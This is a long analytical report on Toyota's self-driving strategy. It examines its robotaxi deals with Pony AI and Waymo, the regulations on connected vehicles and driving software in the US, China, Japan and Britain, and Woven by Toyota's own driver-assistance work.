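Pony AI's break-even claims suggest that the smaller sum may currently be the more profitable one. According to 虎嗅网, the company's calculation for a city includes depreciation of the car and kit, charging, maintenance, insurance and staff on the ground. When a fleet only just breaks even on that measure, the carmaker has been paid in full and the fleet's owner has earned nothing. If fares rise or running costs fall, the gain will go first to the owner and the self-driving company. Toyota would share in it only through the joint venture, its Pony AI shares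 or any undisclosed contract.

Either sum is small for Toyota as a whole. If the group sells about as many cars as it builds, 1,000 robotaxis are 0.01% of annual sales. Toyota would have to sell 100,000 robotaxis every year to reach 1%. If each lasted five and a half years, the fleet would grow to about 550,000.

Toyota would not come near that number even if Pony AI succeeded. 每日经济新闻 reported in August that Pony AI would need at least 40,000 to 50,000 robotaxis before it stopped using up cash. If Toyota supplied all 50,000 and replaced them at the end of their working lives, it would sell about 9,100 a year, or less than 0.1% of its present volume. Robotaxi sales can therefore matter to Toyota's profits only if the market grows far beyond Pony AI's current plans, or if Toyota earns much more per car than it does from private buyers.

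Toyota's stake in Pony AI is worth more than the assumed $30 million in revenue from selling 1,000 cars. Quiver Quantitative's list of recent share sales by Pony AI managers implies a price of about $8.69 a share. At that price, Toyota's stake would be worth about $369 million, or 12 times the car revenue. A 10% change in the share price would raise or lower the stake's value by about $37 million, which is also more than the car revenue.

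## Whether one driving system could serve all of Toyota's markets

National regulations explain only part of Toyota's decision to run two programs. American law bars Pony AI almost completely, and Chinese rules would make it very hard for Waymo to enter China. But Toyota and Waymo have named Japan and the United Kingdom as their first markets, and neither country bans Pony AI's system.

### The United States

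The Commerce Department restricts Chinese and Russian technology in connected vehicles, which are cars that exchange data with outside networks. The rule, *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), was issued by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security and took effect on 17 March 2025. The bureau fears that the Chinese government could order a company to hand over data from American cars or to give the government remote control of them.

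The bureau considered regulating six vehicle systems, including batteries and driver assistance, but settled on two. One is the connectivity system, such as a cellular modem and its software. The other is the automated driving system, which the rule defines as one that can do the entire driving task, even if only in certain conditions. This definition includes Level 4 but not driver assistance. The rule restricts only a driving system's software, so it doesn't ban a Chinese lidar.

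Congress is considering a stricter law, the Connected Vehicle Security Act. EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026) sets out the terms of the latest House version.

| | Commerce Department rule, in force | House bill, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | China and Russia | China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Whole vehicles | No sales by Chinese-controlled makers from model year 2027 | No vehicles mainly designed or made in those countries from 1 January 2027 |
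| Software | Model year 2027 | Model year 2027 |
| Connectivity hardware | Model year 2030, or 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year | 1 January 2030 |
| Expiry | None set | After 15 years, with possible five-year extensions |

The existing rule blocks Pony AI as a supplier and an operator. From model year 2027, no carmaker can sell a new car in the United States with Pony AI's driving software. The rule also bars Chinese-controlled manufacturers from offering commercial services with self-driving cars, and counts a company that adds a driving system to a car as a manufacturer. The bureau expects this ban to cover robotaxis and ride-sharing, according to the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Issues Final Rule to Address Connected Vehicle National Security Concerns*. Pony AI's registration in the Cayman Islands doesn't exempt it, because the rule also covers companies with their headquarters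 or main place of business in China.

One exemption allows software written before 17 March 2026 if no Chinese-controlled company maintains or changes it after that date. To qualify, Pony AI would have to stop updating its own driving system, which no robotaxi service could accept.

The bureau can also authorize a transaction that the rule would otherwise forbid. It decides case by case, considers the risk of data theft and remote control, and doesn't publish its decisions. Recent cases suggest that they are hard to predict:

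- Ford asked for permission to keep importing the Lincoln Nautilus, which it builds in China, as AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026) reported in June.
- Volvo, which belongs to the Chinese group Geely, received an authorization. A letter from the Office of Rep. Debbie Dingell (2026) objected that this seemed to give companies with substantial Chinese ties a way into the market.
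- Polestar, also linked to Geely, did not get one, although it builds one of its models in South Carolina, according to Popa (2026), in *Trump administration bars Polestar from selling new EVs in the US*.

These were ordinary cars. A Chinese system that does all the driving would be a much harder case, because remote control is one of the risks the rule is meant to prevent.

Geely also owns Zeekr, which builds the base vehicle for Waymo's Ojai. Waymo argues that the Ojai complies because Zeekr supplies only the base vehicle, according to Axios' *Waymo's cheaper robotaxis collide with China crackdown* (2026). Bloomberg News' *Waymo to Deploy New Ojai Robotaxi to Expand Public Rides* reports that the base vehicle arrives from China without self-driving or connectivity technology, which Waymo adds in Arizona.

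The rule's definitions support Waymo. A car that can't communicate with a network isn't a connected vehicle, and installing a driving system counts as part of manufacturing. On this reading, the Ojai becomes a finished connected vehicle only in Arizona, with an American company as its manufacturer. Senator Bernie Moreno, a sponsor of the bill, suggested at a hearing that Waymo was using a "backdoor". Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, rejected this, saying the Zeekr vehicles had "no connectivity", Carscoops reported.

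The bill would make that argument useless, because it applies to where a vehicle comes from as well as to its technology. Zeekr's vehicle was designed in Sweden, but the bill would still bar it because it is made in China. Waymo told Axios that it supported the bill's broader aims and would comply with its protections. Waymo may have a large stock of cars by the time a ban starts. The research firm MoffettNathanson estimated that it would import 5,000 Zeekr vehicles by the end of 2026.

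The bill is not yet law. Its House and Senate sponsors announced what they called a deal in principle in early December, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026). The House could vote in the week of 7 December. Under the expedited procedure, the bill would need a two-thirds majority, according to Stumpf's *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042*. It would then need approval from the Senate and President Trump, who has invited Chinese carmakers to build cars in America.

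Under the bill, the United States would bar any bZ4X built at GAC Toyota's plant in Guangzhou, regardless of who wrote its driving software. It could still admit one built in Takaoka with Waymo's system, provided the car's other software and connectivity parts complied.

Toyota would not necessarily gain the orders that Zeekr lost. Axios considers Hyundai's Ioniq 5, which is built in Georgia, the likely replacement. Waymo could also send future Zeekrs to its markets abroad, where they might replace some bZ4Xs.

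### China

China has no equivalent outright ban on American driving software, but a foreign developer faces several requirements that would be expensive to meet, including local permits.

In China, cities issue most of the permits a robotaxi service needs. A company typically starts with road tests with safety staff in the car, then removes the staff, carries passengers and finally charges fares. Each step can require a new approval, which may cover only one district.

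Even Pony AI has to expand in this way. According to its third-quarter results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*, a Guangzhou licence from April 2026 gave it access to more of the city centre. In Shanghai, it has added newly approved driverless vehicles to its service in the Pudong district. This suggests that a permit can depend on the vehicle as well as the company, which may be why the bZ4X began only in Nansha.

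Waymo could in theory apply for the same permits. It would start from nothing in each city and compete with companies that have tested there for years, but a patient company could overcome that disadvantage.

Mapping is a harder problem because China restricts surveying and mapping by foreign companies, which have to use a licensed Chinese partner to collect and handle the data. Under a 2022 notice from China's Ministry of Natural Resources, much of what a self-driving car records, including its position, camera images and lidar data, counts as surveying and mapping. A robotaxi produces such data whenever it drives, so Waymo would need the partner for as long as the service ran.

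China's 2021 regulations on car data add another barrier. Companies must store "important data" in China and pass a government security review before sending it abroad. Important data includes location data from sensitive areas such as military sites, and video from outside the car that shows faces or number plates. Waymo would find it difficult to combine Chinese driving data with the American data it uses to improve its software, so it would probably need separate data storage, computers and engineers in China.

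A newer Chinese requirement widens the difference between the two countries' cars. Kong (2026) reports in *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban* that China is making connectivity mandatory in new cars with driver assistance, and that it will have to support continuous safety monitoring, data recording and remote management. American officials fear remote access when a Chinese company provides it. One car could still satisfy both governments if its connectivity system came from a supplier that neither has blacklisted, but a carmaker may find it simpler to build two versions.

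Under these conditions, **Tesla** began offering its Chinese customers driver assistance on city streets in February 2025, based on the technology it sells in the United States. It builds cars in Shanghai and keeps those customers' data in China. Elon Musk had told investors in January that China would not let Tesla take training video out of the country, and that the American government would not let it train the software in China. Tesla had therefore used publicly available online videos of Chinese streets.

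An American company can thus sell related driving software in both countries, but Tesla's Chinese customers had to watch the road and remained responsible for the driving. A robotaxi needs broader approval, because no driver can correct the software's mistakes on unfamiliar streets. Tesla's example would be evidence against the border explanation only if China also let it run cars without drivers. Tesla also had a factory and a large business in Shanghai before it sought approval, and Waymo has neither.

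No Chinese company could enter the United States with a Level 4 system the way Tesla entered China, because the American rule bans the software itself. Waymo would need a lot of money, a Chinese partner and official goodwill to enter China, while Pony AI would need an exception to American law to enter the United States.

### Japan

Japan has allowed Level 4 driving on public roads since April 2023, when changes to its Road Traffic Act took effect. A driverless service needs one approval for the vehicle and another for its operation.

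The transport ministry approves the vehicle under the Road Transport Vehicle Act. It checks the driving system against safety standards and sets the conditions under which the car may drive itself, such as roads, speeds and weather. The approval applies to a driving system in a particular vehicle, so approval for Waymo's Jaguars would presumably not cover the bZ4X.

The prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the local police, then decides whether a company may operate the car without a driver. The company submits a plan describing where and when the car will run and how staff will respond to a crash or breakdown. It must also appoint a trained supervisor, who can monitor the cars remotely. The commission consults the local mayor before deciding. A company that carries paying passengers also needs authority to run a taxi business. One advantage of working with an established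 operator such as Nihon Kotsu is that it already has this authority.

In September 2026 Waymo was still working with government ministries to secure permits and licences for Tokyo. Toyota's Japanese factory may help with the vehicle approval, because Toyota knows the ministry and can document the base car in detail. Waymo would still need evidence about its software and a decision from the commission on the service.

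Neither approval depends on the developer's nationality. Waymo is a foreign company too, and unlike the American rule, neither law singles out Chinese software. Pony AI could therefore apply, most likely with a Japanese partner to run the service. Toyota would have been an obvious choice because it is a shareholder and has seven years' experience with Pony AI's system.

Pony AI does not appear to be planning a service in Japan. Its third-quarter results mention Croatia, Britain and a preliminary agreement for Kazakhstan, but not Japan. Japanese officials might object to a Chinese company collecting video and location data in Tokyo, and Pony AI may have decided it wasn't worth trying. That political obstacle would be less certain than the American ban. Toyota may also have preferred Waymo for its home market. Waymo's much longer public safety record would be a good reason, since a serious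 crash in Japan would hurt Toyota more than one almost anywhere else.

### The United Kingdom

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, but most of it needs detailed regulations before it can work. Under the full system, the government will authorize a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally without a person watching. The Act requires a safety standard at least as high as that of "careful and competent human drivers".

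An authorized vehicle must have a company that is legally responsible for how it drives, which the Act calls the "authorised self-driving entity" and which can be the carmaker or the software developer. A service with nobody in charge inside the car also needs a licensed operator to deal with problems such as breakdowns. Toyota's choice of role in Britain will therefore reveal something about its strategy. It would leave both jobs to Waymo and its partners if it only wanted to supply cars, but might accept legal responsibility for part of the system if it wanted a lasting place in the business.

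The Act also created a separate permit for passenger services, which allows taxi-like pilots before the rest of the law is ready. Local taxi authorities, including Transport for London, have to consent. In June 2025 the government brought the pilots forward to spring 2026 and scheduled the full system for the second half of 2027.

Waymo and Uber both planned around the earlier date. Lamba and Roy (2025), in *Alphabet's Waymo to Launch Autonomous Ride-Hailing Service in London in 2026*, reported that Waymo would first test in London with safety drivers, with Moove, a vehicle-financing company, as its partner. Uber intended to start driverless trials with the British developer Wayve in spring 2026. Waymo's plan appears to have slipped at least somewhat, because its record of driverless commercial trips still included only American cities in mid-September.

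Toyota plans to send the bZ4X to Britain in the years after the Japanese tests of 2027, so 2028 is the earliest it could arrive. If the government keeps to its timetable, the car will need authorization under the full Act, not just a pilot permit.

Pony AI is also working towards a service in London and is already testing on roads in Manchester, according to *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*. The London service is part of a larger plan with Uber for more than 2,000 robotaxis in five European cities (杨, 2026, *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%*). London could have Waymo, Wayve and Pony AI at once, two of them through Uber's app.

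The Act does not ban Chinese driving software. Pony AI still needs approval, and the British government could add security conditions later. Elsewhere in Europe, the company began carrying invited passengers in Zagreb in September 2026 with no one at the wheel. Passengers there book through Uber or the Croatian company Verne.

The Zagreb service is small. Its cars covered just over 200,000 kilometres between 8 April and the end of October, or about 970 kilometres a day, which three or four busy robotaxis could cover. The service is reasonable evidence that a European regulator will let a Chinese system carry passengers, but not that London will allow hundreds of cars.

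### Which car Pony AI will use in Britain

Pony AI has not named the car model it will use in London or Manchester. If it used the bZ4X, Toyota would be supplying both Waymo and Pony AI in the same city, which would be the best evidence yet that Toyota sells to any developer with a suitable system.

Pony AI is more likely to use another model overseas, because it has overseas agreements with BAIC and GAC and plans to use the bZ4X only in China. GAC Toyota also builds its version for China, where traffic keeps right. Engineering alone wouldn't rule out the bZ4X where traffic keeps left, because a right-hand-drive version is already on sale to private buyers in Britain. Toyota or Pony AI would have to adapt that version for Pony AI's system.

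Neither company has disclosed an agreement that limits where Pony AI may take the bZ4X, but private contracts could include such limits, and both partners would have reasons to want them. Waymo would not want a competitor to benefit from an identical Toyota in London, and GAC might prefer Pony AI to export the Aion V because GAC doesn't have to share the profit from that car with Toyota.

If Pony AI picks an Aion V or an Arcfox for Britain, it might mean that Toyota refused to supply the bZ4X, but cost, timing or the existing agreements with BAIC and GAC would explain the choice just as well. Toyota has some financial protection whichever car Pony AI uses, because it owns almost a tenth of Pony AI's shares and would benefit from the company's success in London even while selling cars to Waymo there.

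### What the law leaves to Toyota

Toyota, like any carmaker that wants robotaxis in both China and the United States, needs at least two driving systems for the foreseeable future. American law alone rules out Pony AI as a single worldwide partner, and Waymo is an unrealistic one because of its difficulties in China.

But the United States isn't among the markets Toyota has named for the bZ4X robotaxi, which are China, Japan and the United Kingdom. Pony AI could apply to operate in all three, so Toyota could have stayed with its older partner. Its decision to work with Waymo in Japan and the United Kingdom needs another explanation, such as Waymo's safety record, Waymo's money or Toyota's wish not to depend on Pony AI.

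The timing also weakens the legal explanation. Toyota partnered with Pony AI in 2019, five years before the Commerce Department began work on its rule. The Waymo agreement fits the explanation better, since Toyota announced it in April 2025, three and a half months after the final rule came out. The rule may have encouraged Toyota to find an American partner, but the two companies had probably been talking for some time by then.

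American law probably matters more for the cars Toyota sells to private buyers than for its robotaxis. A robotaxi fleet can easily use different software in each country because the developer already maintains it separately, but a carmaker would rather spread the cost of one system over millions of private cars. If Toyota based that system on Pony AI's software, it could not sell the self-driving cars in the United States, one of its largest markets. Waymo's software does not face this restriction, which gives Toyota a good reason to keep discussing private cars with Waymo even if Pony AI's system is cheaper.

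The rule lets Toyota share much of the car itself between the two programs. It doesn't cover backup brakes or steering motors, and it exempts firmware, the basic software that controls a single device. Toyota could therefore use parts it developed for the Guangzhou robotaxi in an American version. It would have to keep Pony AI's driving software out of that version, because whoever imports or sells the car must certify where its driving software came from.

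Japan and Britain could still adopt restrictions like the American ones. Toyota may have chosen Waymo partly as a precaution, since replacing a banned driving system would be slow. That would be sensible, but it would still be a business decision about a possible law. If Britain approves Pony AI's system and Toyota still limits the Pony AI bZ4X to China, the reason will no longer be a legal one.

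## Toyota's other driving partners and its own software

A driving system of its own would make Toyota less dependent on Waymo and Pony AI. Toyota has been developing one for about ten years, through several reorganizations. In August 2026 it set a date for selling private cars with advanced driver assistance that it is developing itself. It still relies on other companies for driverless vehicles.

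### Ten years of in-house development

Toyota founded the Toyota Research Institute in North America in 2016, according to Yu, and invested in Uber's self-driving unit, Aurora and Pony AI. Yu interprets this as a bet on both private cars and driverless vehicles.

Toyota's early researchers worried about people and machines sharing the driving, as did Waymo's engineers after people fell asleep at the wheel while its system drove. According to Automotive News, the two companies drew opposite conclusions. Waymo decided to build only cars that never need a human driver. Toyota developed Guardian, a system that left a person in charge and took over only in an emergency. That choice probably gave Toyota more practice in helping drivers than in replacing them.

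In 2018 Toyota set up Toyota Research Institute – Advanced Development (TRI-AD) with Denso and Aisin, two large parts manufacturers in its group. *Woven by Toyota, Inc* gives the company's purpose as unifying and strengthening Toyota's software for automated driving and safety. The work led to Teammate, the driver-assistance system that Toyota launched on selected models in 2021.

TRI-AD became part of a new group, Woven Planet, in January 2021. Woven by Toyota described the change at the time as a move to a more agile, "software-first" way of developing cars. Three months later, Woven Planet agreed to buy the self-driving unit of the American ride-hailing company Lyft. The unit was called Level 5, after the SAE level it hoped to reach, the highest, at which a car can drive itself anywhere. Toyota has not opened a robotaxi service of its own since.

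By 2023 the group had its present name, Woven by Toyota, and described itself as leading Toyota's development of automated driving. It was also promoting Arene, a platform for developing and running a car's software. In July 2026, six weeks before Toyota announced its new plans, Yu argued that automated driving had become less central to Toyota. Yu based this view largely on the shift towards Arene.

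### What Woven by Toyota does in 2026

Arene has reached more customers than any other part of Woven's work. WardsAuto reports that it first appeared in the 2026 RAV4, where it supports the infotainment and safety systems. John Absmeier, Woven's chief technology officer, said Toyota would extend it to cheap and expensive cars "in every region of the world". In November 2026, Woven by Toyota (2026) announced that Arene would expand to the large Sequoia SUV and the Tundra pickup truck.

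Arene is a software platform, not a driving system, but it could affect how much Toyota depends on suppliers of driving software. If Toyota controls the platform, it can test a supplier's software with its own tools and decide when customers get an update. It might also be easier to replace one supplier's driving software with another's, or with Toyota's own. A carmaker that buys the computer, the platform and the driving software as a single package has less freedom to make these choices.

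Woven by Toyota is also still developing a driving system. *KAKEZAN 2026*, the company's account of a technology show it held in April, describes "a single, production-grade stack" with the potential to scale from driver assistance to full automation. Woven does not claim that the system can drive without a human today.

Woven plans to improve the system through what it calls an active learning loop. In active learning, developers look for situations where a model performs badly or its output is uncertain, then train it on more examples of them instead of on whatever the cars record. Dushyant Wadivkar, who leads Woven's work on automated driving, told WardsAuto that Toyota intends to automate the whole loop. For now, a developer always supervises it. Toyota tests its Arene-based systems in California, Michigan and Japan, including at Woven City, a test town it built on the site of a former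 car plant in Shizuoka.

Toyota also gathers its own training data. In a public notice, *車外画像データを用いた AI運転支援システムに関する実証実験*, it told residents of three cities near Woven City that test cars would film the roads from April to September 2026. Toyota would use the video to research and develop AI driver assistance, keep it for about five years, and not give it to other companies except where the law allows. Toyota would have little reason to collect such data if it meant to buy a finished system. But a few test cars in three small cities can't supply the variety of traffic that a robotaxi fleet or millions of customers' cars encounter, so the project looks like fairly early research.

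Some of Woven's most publicized AI work is for monitoring streets rather than driving cars. Its AI Vision Engine is a model that interprets video of Woven City and describes what is happening there, so that other systems can warn drivers or adjust traffic, which might prevent accidents.

In a speech that Toyota Times published, Woven's chief executive, Hajime Kumabe, compared the company to a tugboat pulling a much larger ship. He listed automated driving first among the changes under way. The comparison implies that Woven, though small, is meant to change Toyota as a whole, which a few thousand robotaxis would not do.

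### The driver-assistance system planned for 2028

Toyota presented its plans for automated driving on 27 August 2026. News On Japan's *Toyota Targets Autonomous Driving From 2028* reports that private cars will get a "Level 2++" system from 2028, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel even on ordinary roads. Toyota also aims to have Level 4 commercial vehicles by 2030.

Carmakers use "Level 2++", a label that isn't in SAE's standard, for Level 2 systems that can handle city streets as well as motorways while the driver still watches the road. Loupia (2026), in *Toyota veut des voitures capables de presque conduire toutes seules dès 2028*, is therefore right to insist that this is not autonomous driving, and Jiji Press overstates what the 2028 cars can do when it describes them as having a self-driving system.

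福布斯中文网's *丰田2027年秋季在中国率先生产电动SUV，2028年自研L2++* (2026), which draws on a report in Nikkei Asia, describes the system as developed in-house. According to Zhitong Finance's *Entering the market with AI+ “guardrail” dual technology path* (2026), an end-to-end neural network makes the driving decisions, and a separate set of rules, the "guardrail", intervenes when the network does something unexpected. The rules should also help Toyota trace the cause of an accident, since engineers can read a rule but can't easily tell why a neural network made a particular choice.

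Like Toyota, Waymo checks its system's planned moves before the car makes them. For Toyota's approach to succeed, its rules must be strict enough to catch the network's mistakes, but not so strict that the car brakes unnecessarily and drivers switch the system off.

Toyota expects the technology to reduce injuries in traffic accidents by about 60%. The reports don't give a baseline for this figure, which is a forecast for a product more than a year away. The forecast isn't comparable with Waymo's figures, which come from past crashes.

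Akihiro Sarada, who heads Toyota's software development center, said Toyota would develop the technology to Level 4 but sell it as Level 2++. This would let Toyota earn money from the system, and perhaps collect data from customers' cars, before it is good enough to drive alone. Until then, the driver would have to correct its mistakes.

A Level 4 car needs backup steering, braking and power, so Toyota could not make a 2028 private car driverless with a software update unless it had built in that equipment from the start. The backups add cost, and a buyer of a Level 2++ car has little reason to pay for them. Toyota does know how to build them, though, because the bZ4X robotaxis need them too.

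The plan follows Tesla's order, with driver assistance first and robotaxis later. Yu argues that the traditional carmakers underestimated Level 4 and went straight for robotaxis, which took years longer than expected. Tesla released the first test version of its Full Self-Driving software in October 2020, so Toyota will be more than seven years behind.

Developing the system itself may not put Toyota far behind its Japanese competitors. Nissan, which will use a model from Wayve, plans to put advanced driver assistance in some cars in Japan during fiscal 2027, which ends in March 2028. Honda is aiming for 2028. If all three keep to their schedules, Nissan's lead over Toyota could be less than a year. But announced dates can be hard to meet, as Volkswagen and Bosch found. Toyota also does not plan to extend its system to more models until 2030.

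### Other partners

Toyota or the partner has confirmed each of the following arrangements, which exclude those with Waymo and Pony AI.

| Partner | Start | Market | Vehicle | What the partner provides | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Siennas from autumn 2021 | United States | Sienna | Level 4 driving system | Aurora was mainly a trucking company by April 2025 |
| May Mobility | Siennas from autumn 2021 | United States | Sienna | Level 4 driving system | In commercial service in April 2025 |
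| Nvidia | 2025 | Undisclosed | Future private cars | Computer and operating system | Toyota is developing the cars |
| Tier IV | Demonstration in April 2026, investment in June 2026 | Japan | e-Palette | Level 4 driving system | Technology agreement in place |

One risk of depending on developers is that they may change their plans. Aurora adopted the Sienna for a taxi service but then concentrated on trucks, so it no longer needed a minivan. Toyota lost little, because it could offer the same prepared Sienna to May Mobility and Pony AI.

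Toyota's work with **Tier IV**, a Japanese self-driving developer, is the most revealing of the four. It centers on the e-Palette, an electric vehicle that can serve as a shuttle bus or a mobile shop. Toyota began selling the e-Palette on 15 September 2025 and hopes to have a Level 4 version as early as fiscal 2027 (Toyota, 2025). A slow shuttle on a fixed route is one of the easiest ways to introduce a driverless vehicle, so the e-Palette would be an obvious first use for Woven's own system.

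But the e-Palette that Tier IV planned to show at a Tokyo technology fair in April 2026 had Tier IV's system, according to PR Times' *TIER IV to exhibit Toyota's "e-Palette" at SusHi Tech Tokyo 2026* (2026). *Toyota backs Tier IV in level 4 autonomous vehicle push* (Vimal, 2026) reports that two months later, Toyota bought a minority stake in Tier IV and signed a memorandum on working together. One demonstration doesn't establish which company's system Toyota will use in the Level 4 version. Still, Toyota would have less need to invest in Tier IV if its own Level 4 system were nearly finished.

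**Nvidia's** role is different because it supplies the computer that runs the driving software. Awan (2026), in *Toyota builds AI-defined mobility platform with Nvidia*, reports that Toyota's Level 2++ cars will use Nvidia's Drive AGX computer and DriveOS operating system. Toyota could still write the driving software itself, in which case Nvidia would not decide how the car behaves in traffic. Switching to another chip supplier would take time and money because engineers would have to adapt and retest the software. Nvidia also sells complete driving systems, so Toyota could buy more from it later if its own software disappointed.

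### Waymo's technology in private cars

Toyota's dependence on Waymo could grow most through the cars it sells to the public. In April 2025 the two companies said they would explore how Waymo's technology and Toyota's knowledge of vehicles could improve the next generation of personally owned vehicles, and they mentioned both driver assistance and automated driving. Waymo's published version of the joint statement included a stronger claim, that Waymo would "now begin to incorporate aspects of its technology" for such cars. Mawakana spoke of bringing that technology "to Toyota customers".

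Eighteen months later, in October 2026, the companies had no product, model or date to announce. Toyota said in one sentence that they would "continue to explore the future of autonomous driving technology" for personally owned Toyotas. It didn't specify whose technology the cars would use. It also no longer mentioned driver assistance, perhaps because Toyota had announced its own driver-assistance system nine weeks earlier.

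The Japanese text is slightly more encouraging than the English, because only the Japanese describes the companies' planned work on road safety data as a step towards future collaboration of this kind. But the verb it uses for private cars is 検討, which means to consider or examine and commits neither company to anything. The safest conclusion is that the talks survived but the robotaxi work moved much faster.

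There are ordinary reasons for slow progress. A robotaxi can earn money all day to pay for its sensors, while a private car is parked most of the time. Waymo's cars work within areas it has mapped, return to depots where staff clean the sensors, and can get help from a remote team. A private owner expects to drive to another city and will not always keep the cameras clean. The companies could start with driver assistance, which needs less of this support. Waymo avoided driver assistance for years, but Abuelsamid thought in 2025 that the company might have "stepped away from the dogma".

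A licence for private cars would matter far more to Toyota than the number of robotaxis it sells. Waymo pays Toyota in the robotaxi program, but Toyota would pay Waymo for a private-car licence, and the amounts could be large. Supplying a 50,000-strong Pony AI fleet would bring Toyota about $270 million a year, at the 9,100 cars a year and $29,800 a car assumed earlier. If Toyota put a licensed driving system in a million private cars a year, a tenth of its group's production, a fee of only $270 per car would cost it the same amount. The companies have not disclosed any fee, and a system that can drive itself would probably cost much more.

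Toyota would also find it harder to leave Waymo once it had put Waymo's system in private cars. If Waymo stopped ordering bZ4Xs, Toyota could sell the same basic car to private buyers. But if the companies fell out after Toyota had sold private cars with Waymo's system, Toyota would still owe the owners updates and repairs for many years. New models would need another system, and probably different sensors and computers, which could take several years to develop. Buyers who had chosen the car for Waymo's system might go to another carmaker that offered it.

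However, licensing could be safer for Toyota's customers. Waymo has evidence from driverless miles that Woven can't match, and Toyota says it aims to eliminate traffic accidents. If Toyota's own system proved clearly worse, the company would struggle to justify keeping Waymo's out of its cars just to stay independent. Toyota could limit its dependence on Waymo by licensing the system only for expensive models, or by keeping its own system as standard and offering Waymo's as an option.

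### A system in reserve or a licence for each market

Toyota could be using partners until its own driving system is ready. Or it could intend to license the best available system in each market and limit its own work to the platform and the car. The evidence differs between robotaxis and private cars.

Toyota appears to be treating its own system for private cars as more than a fallback. It has a date for the system and a supplier for the computer, and Sarada has said the engineering will aim at Level 4. The talks with Waymo about private cars have produced no commitment. When Toyota announced its own system in August, it was still considering a robotaxi business with Waymo, with no launch date. It then completed the robotaxi agreement without giving up its own plans. In its headline on the day of that agreement, Woven said it would "further advance automated driving development" in the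 next phase of the collaboration, so it seems to expect to gain from Waymo rather than be replaced by it.

Toyota relies on partners for driverless vehicles, and Woven's system is at best a distant alternative. Woven has not announced a driverless public service or published a safety record. Because Toyota doesn't have its own robotaxi system ready, it can't credibly threaten to switch to one if Waymo or Pony AI demands too much. It can threaten to work more closely with another developer, which may be one reason it has so many partners.

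Toyota can have several partners in one market, however. In Japan it works with Waymo on taxis and Tier IV on shuttles, and May Mobility has its own project there. Toyota seems to choose partners by the type of vehicle and service as well as by country. The Japanese market for these services may be small for some time. The government's target for 2030 is 10,000 self-driving buses, taxis and other vehicles, equal to about 0.1% of the Toyota group's annual production.

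Toyota's executives have generally argued for partnerships without suggesting that the company should stop developing its own technology. Absmeier said at Woven's April show that no single company could eliminate traffic accidents, and Nakajima used almost the same words in October. Nakajima was more specific at a July event, according to the Toyota Mobility Foundation's account. He said that even as automated driving improves, a car alone physically cannot prevent some accidents, including some with pedestrians, so roads and cars need to work together. On this view, the driving system is only one part of safety, and Toyota can still contribute something distinctive if another company supplies that system.

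The reports of the August plans don't include a budget. Toyota put 100 billion yen (about $670 million) into a new investment company, Toyota Invention Partners, in September 2025, according to JCN Newswire, but that money is for strategic investments in general. Even if all of it went into driving software, it would be about a fifteenth of what GM and others spent on Cruise. Toyota's spending inside Woven could be much larger. Without that figure, it is difficult to judge whether Toyota is spending enough to reach Level 4 or only enough to produce good driver assistance.

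Toyota is most likely to need to license another company's driving system for private cars in China. China's restrictions on mapping and exporting data would hinder Waymo there, and would also make it harder for Woven to train a system on Chinese streets. Toyota plans to build its next electric SUV in China first, from autumn 2027, before its own Level 2++ system is due. Chinese buyers already expect good driver assistance, so Toyota may have to launch the car with a local supplier's system and then decide whether its own is good enough to replace it.
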